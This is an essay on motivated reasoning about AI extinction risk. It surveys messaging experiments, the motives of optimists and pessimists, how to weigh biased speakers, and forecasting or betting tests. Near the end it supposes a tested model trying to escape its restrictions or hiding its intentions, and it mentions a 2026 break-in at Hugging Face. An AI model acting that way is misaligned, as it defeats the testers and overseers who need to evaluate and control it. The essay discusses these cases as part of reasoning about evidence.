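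Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last, but they have a professional interest in the strategy they recommend. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so one of the six themes would finish last even if all of them made people more likely to act.

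One of their explanations is that people avoid reminders of death, which is close to what anticipatory utility would predict. They also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, and that people pay little attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. The last explanation fits their results best, because thoughts of death didn't stop people from caring about some other dangers. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although they also bring mass death to mind. When focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

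A randomised trial in Britain produced a similar ranking. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, the research organisation Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The lab wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Across all the harms together, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so reading about AI can lead to action.

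The forum post reports the same pattern outside the trial. About 300 people joined the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest, in London, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania. But attending a protest can take a day and signing a petition takes a minute, so the comparison is weak evidence of which danger motivates people more.

Environmental harms may score highest because people can do something about them. Neighbours of a planned data centre, for example, can go to a meeting and try to stop it. That fits Caplin's and Witte's accounts, in which fear leads to action when a remedy is available. But the harm from a data centre is also sooner and more certain than extinction, which would be a good reason to act even for someone who felt no fear.

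The messages people call compelling may also differ from the ones that move them. *Tell don’t ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people preferred gentle, polite messages when the researchers asked what would motivate them, but people on Facebook engaged more with urgent instructions and pictures of climate damage. Someone who ranks a message about extinction last might still click on it, although a click is a very small action.

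### Fear and hope about the climate

Researchers have tested alarming messages about climate change for much longer than messages about AI. In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 American students an article about global warming. Every version presented the same scientific evidence, but some ended with disaster and others with possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, those who read the ending about disaster became more sceptical about global warming than those who read the one about solutions. In a second experiment with 45 people, Feinberg and Willer first led some to think of the world as just. An alarming video then made this group more sceptical than the rest.

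We would expect this if premise 2 is true. A possible solution is no evidence that the planet is warming, so it shouldn't affect whether someone believes that it is. However, Feinberg and Willer think the disastrous ending failed because it threatened people's belief that the world is just, which is different from wanting to feel hopeful. The samples were also small, and the effect depended on the kind of reader.

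A far larger study found that the best message depends on the campaigner's goal. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Provoking negative emotions raised information sharing on social media the most, by 12.1%. But when people could get trees planted by doing a tedious task, no intervention made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

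People who mainly wanted to stop thinking about climate change probably wouldn't have shared frightening information about it. The participants' reluctance to do the tedious task fits Caplin's account better, since a few trees would do little to relieve fear of climate change. But some of them may just have been tired after the intervention.

### Hope that people don't believe

A hopeful message can fail because people don't believe it. Engagious also tested a script that promised AI would greatly improve health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims and rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. If people chose beliefs for their pleasantness, participants should have liked this script.

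Pairing a good future with a bad one may not help either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two descriptions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. The descriptions came either as a factual report or as letters that an AI system had written in the voice of a stranger from 2050 or the parent's own grown child.

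Among the 1,654 parents who read both descriptions, the letters increased empathy for people living in 2050. They had no detectable effect on fear, hope, donations to a tree-planting charity or support for climate policies. A letter from the parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

The letters made the good future seem better and the bad one worse. In Caplin and Leahy's formula, a wider gap between the two should make people more optimistic. But parents who read the letters rated the good future as 0.3 to 0.4 points less likely, on a seven-point scale, than parents who read the report. This is the opposite of what wishful thinking would predict, though Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. A vivid account of success may remind people how much would have to go right.

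The study contains a possible sign of information avoidance. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the initial checks, almost a third did not read both descriptions. If the three groups were about equal at the start, roughly eight in ten parents finished the report but only about six in ten finished the letters. Some may have stopped because a letter from their child about a ruined world upset them, or because the letters took more effort to read. Those who finished may also have cared more about the climate than those who gave up, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

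### Making a distant danger feel close

If people ignore AI catastrophe because it seems remote, campaigners could try to make it feel personal. That might backfire, since a danger that is easier to imagine causes more dread, which gives people a stronger motive to deny it.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested personal stories about two other dangers. Some participants worked with an AI system to write about their own lives after cuts to science funding had delayed a medical appointment by 14 months, or after a cyberattack had disabled satellites. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. The two experiments had 1,007 and 894 participants.

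Writing the personal story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for protective policies also rose, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. The rise for science funding was smaller, and statistically unclear, when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the personal story with unrelated writing. They suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage.

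Closeness therefore did not turn people against the policies, as it might have if it had led them to deny the danger. But the researchers did not ask how likely people thought a satellite attack was, so some participants may have supported precautions while underestimating the risk. People can also expect to survive a satellite attack, and governments can spend money to prevent one. An account of one's own death in an AI catastrophe could have a different effect.

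Such stories can be too frightening to be credible. Among participants who gave specific criticisms of the satellite exercise, 37% found the story implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The technique could also make an invented danger feel close.

### Testing the danger and the remedy separately

None of these experiments on AI varied the danger and the remedy independently, so they can't show whether hope makes a warning easier to believe. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same evidence that an AI race could end in catastrophe, then telling half of them that inspectors could reliably enforce a treaty and the other half that any country could easily cheat. They would then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is without a treaty.

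Someone who follows the evidence should give the same answer in both groups, because the quality of the inspectors doesn't affect what happens without them. If Witte is right, people who hear that a treaty would fail will tend to give a lower estimate, because they are more likely to deny the danger. Feinberg and Willer's students showed a similar pattern.

Caplin and Leahy's formula, the most precise model of wishful thinking, predicts no difference between the groups. If a treaty will probably prevent the race, a person has less to gain from playing down what the race would do, but also less to lose from being wrong about it, and the two effects cancel out. A difference between the groups would therefore support the idea that people deny dangers they can't escape, but not the formula.

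The researchers would also need to know whether participants liked the treaty. Some conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that China would ignore limits that America accepted, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules on companies. Good inspectors give hope to people who want a treaty, but they also make one more likely, which could give people who would hate it a reason to deny the danger.

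## Motives for pessimism, and what a motive can prove

Pessimists can also believe what suits them. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone may enjoy having important work, the respect of friends who agree, or the attention a warning brings. Critics cite these motives to dismiss warnings about AI, just as others dismiss reassurance because hope is pleasant.

### What people can gain from fearing AI

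A mathematician and computer scientist who once thought of working on AI safety later decided that biased thinking had caused most of their belief in the danger. Their skills already offered "wealth, fun, respect, power", which left only "cosmic significance" to desire, and they could get that from work that might decide whether the universe ends up lifeless or full of happiness. *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* describes a similar suspicion. Its writer was interested in machine learning before hearing about AI risk, so it seemed "a bit too fishy" that AI risk turned out to be the most important problem to work on.

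The mathematician also blamed two habits unrelated to motives, one of which was describing computers as if they had intentions. People imagine a "self-driving" car as a well-meaning driver, but they would trust a "pre-driven" car, which follows rules its makers wrote in advance, only the way they trust a bridge. No argument for AI risk still convinced the mathematician once it was reworded to leave out intentions. Arguments can pass that test more easily now, because the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is alarming even when described without intentions.

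The other habit was giving probabilities as percentages, which makes it feel absurd to write thirty zeros. As some evidence for this, a comment in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* cites a study in which the public's estimate of an existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers phrased the question differently. A high estimate may therefore come from the form of the question rather than from a motive.

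People may also be pessimistic because they want standing within a group. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he turned to AI safety, writes in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that people may be attached to a theory or a community, or may like to see themselves as "willing to look doom in the face". But a wish for respect can also lower the risk estimates people give, as it seems to have done when Geoffrey Hinton gave a lower figure in public than he privately believed.

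In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, emphasises attention as a motive for pessimism. He has seen people make mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stick to it. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about a policy's effects instead.

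Money could also be a motive for pessimism. One critic pointed out that MIRI, which warns that AI will probably kill everyone, pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000, and suggested that donors would stop giving if the two men announced that the risk was low. The critic was answering someone who distrusted the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, because they would profit from faster AI. Others replied that Yudkowsky and Soares could earn as much elsewhere, while a founder of Mechanize might become a billionaire.

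Yudkowsky said that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s. Both changes were toward greater alarm, so they show that he can change his mind but not that he could easily become less worried. The Mechanize founder said that he had publicly doubted the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start an AI company. If so, the prospect of profit did not create his doubts, though it could make them harder to give up.

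### Guarding against disappointment

A student may expect to fail an exam so that failing will hurt less. Suppose her true chance of passing is 50%, and she believes it is q. She gets pleasure equal to q while she waits, and suffers disappointment equal to 3q if she fails. On average she gains q and loses 1.5q, so she is best off expecting to fail. If her disappointment would be only q, she loses just 0.5q on average, so she is best off expecting to pass.

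This explanation works poorly for extinction, because nobody would be left to feel disappointed. A pessimist might still look forward to relief if all goes well, but while the student will feel relief on the day of her results, there may never be a day when people learn that AI is safe. In the meantime, the pessimist lives with dread. Guarding against disappointment makes more sense for outcomes that people would survive, such as losing their jobs or gradually losing control of AI systems.

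### Reasons for dismissing the danger

A writer on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, invented five characters who dismiss the danger or keep quiet about it for psychological reasons. A manager at a technology company looks forward to buying a house and paying for his daughter's education, and thoughts of extinction threaten those plans. A scientist who learned as a child to cope with pain by denying it now does the same with AI. A young researcher hears confident speakers at a conference and skips her slides about extinction. A podcast host can't picture how a catastrophe would happen. A software developer dislikes the emotional tone of people who warn about AI risk.

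Anticipatory utility could explain how the manager and the scientist behave. The other three characters would behave the same way even if they felt no hope or dread. The researcher, for example, is mainly afraid of looking foolish. The characters are fictional, so they illustrate how people might think but do not show how many people do. The writer accepts that there are also rational arguments against AI risk.

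One reader's reply is better evidence because it describes a real change of mind. He had found the arguments for AI risk fairly convincing and had no coherent answer to them, but the conclusion "just sounded silly", like something from science fiction. He used to reply that people in the nineteenth century had expected electricity to raise the dead. Nothing in his account suggests he was trying to avoid dread.

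### Whether the theory can cover pessimism

Expecting a disaster is unpleasant, so anticipatory utility alone gives people a reason to underestimate the danger, not to exaggerate it. Yet some participants in experiments on wishful thinking consistently saw threats that were not there. Explaining their behavior requires another motive, such as a desire to feel important or to avoid disappointment. Feeling important or accepted today is not a feeling about the future, and if anticipatory utility included it, the term would cover any reason for liking a belief.

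If economists can add tastes freely, the theory can explain any belief. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant claimed that AI safety workers inflate the danger for money and status. Another replied that AI developers could just as easily play it down for the same reasons, and that the same accusation would apply to nuclear war or climate change. This made the explanation "so easy to vary" that it was unconvincing without further evidence.

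A single motive can lead to opposite beliefs. *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* suggests that intellectuals and artists accept weak arguments against AI because AI threatens their livelihoods. A novelist with this motive might say that AI is too stupid to write well, which makes a takeover seem unlikely, or that it is dangerous and governments should stop it.

Researchers can still use tastes to make useful predictions if they choose the tastes before they look at what people believe. Someone who wants to feel important should prefer a danger that her own work can reduce. She can see her career as very important if she thinks research like hers could cut the risk from 20% to 15%, but not if she thinks the risk is 99% whatever anyone does. A desire for importance therefore explains belief in the treaty story better than belief in the runaway story. Someone who wants to fit in should change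 her estimate when she moves to a group with different views, and someone who wants attention should sound more alarmed in public than in private.

Experimenters can also give people a motive. Herd describes a study by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski in which participants took a personality test and were then told that they matched the character of a nation such as France, which the researchers had actually assigned at random. This trivial loyalty had a small but clear effect on how people judged information. In an older study by Dawson and colleagues, people had to test a rule, and the right method was to look for evidence that would refute it. About 15% of people did this in general, but about 50% did when the rule implied that they might die early or that an unflattering stereotype about them was true.

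Outside such experiments, motives are much harder to detect. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that for any person with a motive, there is an imaginary person with no motive and different starting beliefs who updates by Bayes' rule and ends up with exactly the same opinions. The proof applies when researchers know only a rough sign of someone's motive, such as her political party, and do not know what she believed beforehand. An engineer at an AI company who dismisses an alarming report may be protecting her hopes, or she may already have had good reasons to expect such reports to be wrong.

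### From a motive to a mistake

People who accuse optimists of wishful thinking often argue as follows.

1. Believing that AI is safe comforts you.
2. You believe it because it comforts you.
3. A belief that someone holds for comfort doesn't rest on evidence.
4. Your belief is therefore unfounded.
5. AI is therefore dangerous.

The step from 1 to 2 fails because true beliefs can be comforting too. A patient who reads that her tumour is harmless feels better, but she believes the report because of the laboratory's work. To establish premise 2, a critic would have to show that she would not accept an unpleasant conclusion supported by equally strong evidence.

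Premise 3 is too strong because people can have more than one reason for a belief. A researcher may first doubt AI risk because the idea upsets her, then spend years studying safety methods and find good grounds for her doubts. Her original motive may have made her search one-sided, but she still has those grounds.

Even if her belief is unfounded, step 5 doesn't follow, because the belief may still be true. A nervous passenger who expects a safe landing because she can't bear the alternative may also be right.

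The same argument works in reverse. A critic can say that people believe AI is dangerous because the belief makes them feel important, so the belief is unfounded and AI is safe. Since both motives exist, if arguments of this form were valid, they would prove that AI is both dangerous and safe.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* shows that psychological explanations for pessimism settle little. It attributes experts' fear of AI partly to a general foreboding about the future and partly to motivated reasoning, which leads clever people to build arguments around an emotion. After a reader objected, the author agreed that armchair psychoanalysis "isn't really useful", but argued that known errors in groups of forecasters still matter. If experts generally overestimate the risks in their own field, for example, we can adjust for that without guessing what any of them feels.

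The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He notes that anyone can name a bias for either side of almost any question. People may favour moon colonies because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose them because they distrust technology. He thinks it is fair to mention a bias if it is surprising news, if someone can measure it or if a less biased source is available. It would be surprising news that a company paid for the only safety study of its own model, and an independent study would be a less biased source. An optimist's wish to survive meets none of the three conditions.

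Alexander also points out that the person with the most at stake may know the most. Ignoring engineers at AI companies, for example, would remove some bias but also a lot of information.

### How much to discount what someone says

A motive matters when we have to take someone's word. Suppose a listener thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be low or high. A speaker with a motive to reassure her would say "the risk is low" 90% of the time if it were low and 60% of the time if it were high. In 200 cases, half of them low-risk, he would say "low" 90 times when it is true and 60 times when it is false. Hearing him say it therefore raises the chance that the risk is low from 50% to 90 out of 150, or 60%.

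A more candid speaker might say "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low, but only 10% of the time when it is high. A listener who started with a 50% estimate that the risk is low would raise it to 90% on hearing "low." If the speaker said "low" 90% of the time regardless of the risk, her estimate would stay at 50%.

| Speaker | Chance that the risk is low after he says "low" | Chance that the risk is high after he says "high" |
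|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 90% |
| Motivated to reassure | 60% | 80% |
| Pays no attention to the truth | 50% | 50% |

The speaker's motive makes his reassurance less informative, but it doesn't make it evidence of danger. At worst, the listener should ignore him and keep her original estimate. The exception is a speaker who is more likely to call the risk low when it is high than when it is low, such as a company that advertises its safety record only after an accident.

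A speaker with a motive for optimism is much more informative when he says the risk is high, because he rarely says so when it isn't. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. If a campaigner whose income depends on alarm says a new system is safe, her reassurance deserves more weight than her usual warnings.

Agreement among speakers can be misleading. If ten speakers like the motivated one each judged the evidence separately and all said "low", the odds would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If nine of them were repeating the first, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. Herd thinks such double-counting is a serious problem in discussions of AI risk, where people often adjust their estimates toward those of experts they respect.

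When a speaker gives arguments rather than just an opinion, the listener can check them, and his motive does not weaken a sound argument. But he also chooses which arguments she hears. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 tosses it will land tails about 100 times, so someone who reports only those tosses can make the coin look heavily biased toward tails without lying. An AI company could publish 100 safety tests that its model passed, and a campaigner could publish 100 that it failed. The listener needs to know how many tests were run and who selected the published ones.

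Motives also affect who bothers to argue. *Motivation gaps* observes that writing a good article against a cause takes a lot of effort, so the people who do it tend to dislike the cause intensely. Those who think AI risk is mildly exaggerated have little reason to spend months explaining why. Lazy or hostile published criticism therefore doesn't show that the people who worry about AI are right.

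### Tests that could catch either side

Herd estimates how much bias could accumulate as a person chooses, evaluates and remembers evidence, and hears from others who do the same. By his figures, evenly balanced evidence would leave a typical thinker 86% confident in the side she favours, and a careful scientist 69% confident. He stresses that several of the figures are guesses, and he assumes that the biases multiply at each stage. But his calculation applies equally to optimists and pessimists, so a fair test for bias should be able to detect it in both.

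Researchers could ask pessimists and optimists to forecast the answers to 100 questions about AI incidents over the next year. If the pessimists expect 40 incidents, the optimists expect 5 and 20 happen, both groups were wrong in the direction of their views. Repeating the exercise would show whether this was bad luck. It would not show which group is right about extinction, since people who predict next year's incidents well can still be bad at predicting the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet.

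The scoring also has to treat both groups alike. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* says that a well-known comparison between experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, combined the two groups' predictions in different ways. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

A bet may reveal whether people mean what they say, because they lose money if they are wrong. Betting on extinction is awkward because a pessimist who wins can't collect, but the sceptic can pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 60% expects to repay only $80. Someone who puts it at 10% expects to repay $180, so she would sensibly refuse unless she badly needed the money. The bet can therefore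 test only very high estimates.

Bets on smaller questions are easier to settle. One AI safety researcher has bet at eight-to-one odds that the scenario *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than its lead author's previous forecast. But in the argument about MIRI and Mechanize, two people could not find a bet that would settle their disagreement over how much an endorsement from Yudkowsky would be worth to an AI company.

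Researchers could also ask people to judge a study before they know its result. Herd cites Celniker and Ditto (2024), who found that people rated a study's methods much lower when its results contradicted their politics and beliefs than when they did not know the results. Optimists and pessimists about AI could agree on whether a safety test is well designed before seeing its result, so that neither side could wait for an unwelcome result before objecting to the design.

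Finally, people can say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Before a company tests a new model, a pessimist might write that she will lower her estimate of the risk if the model never tries to escape its restrictions, and an optimist that he will raise his if it does. Someone whose estimate would rise either way has made a mistake, because if an escape attempt is evidence of danger, its absence must be at least slight evidence of safety. A pessimist might say that the lack of an attempt shows only that the model is hiding its intentions, and an optimist might say that an attempt shows only that the tests are working. Either could be right, but they should say so before the test and explain what result would count against them.
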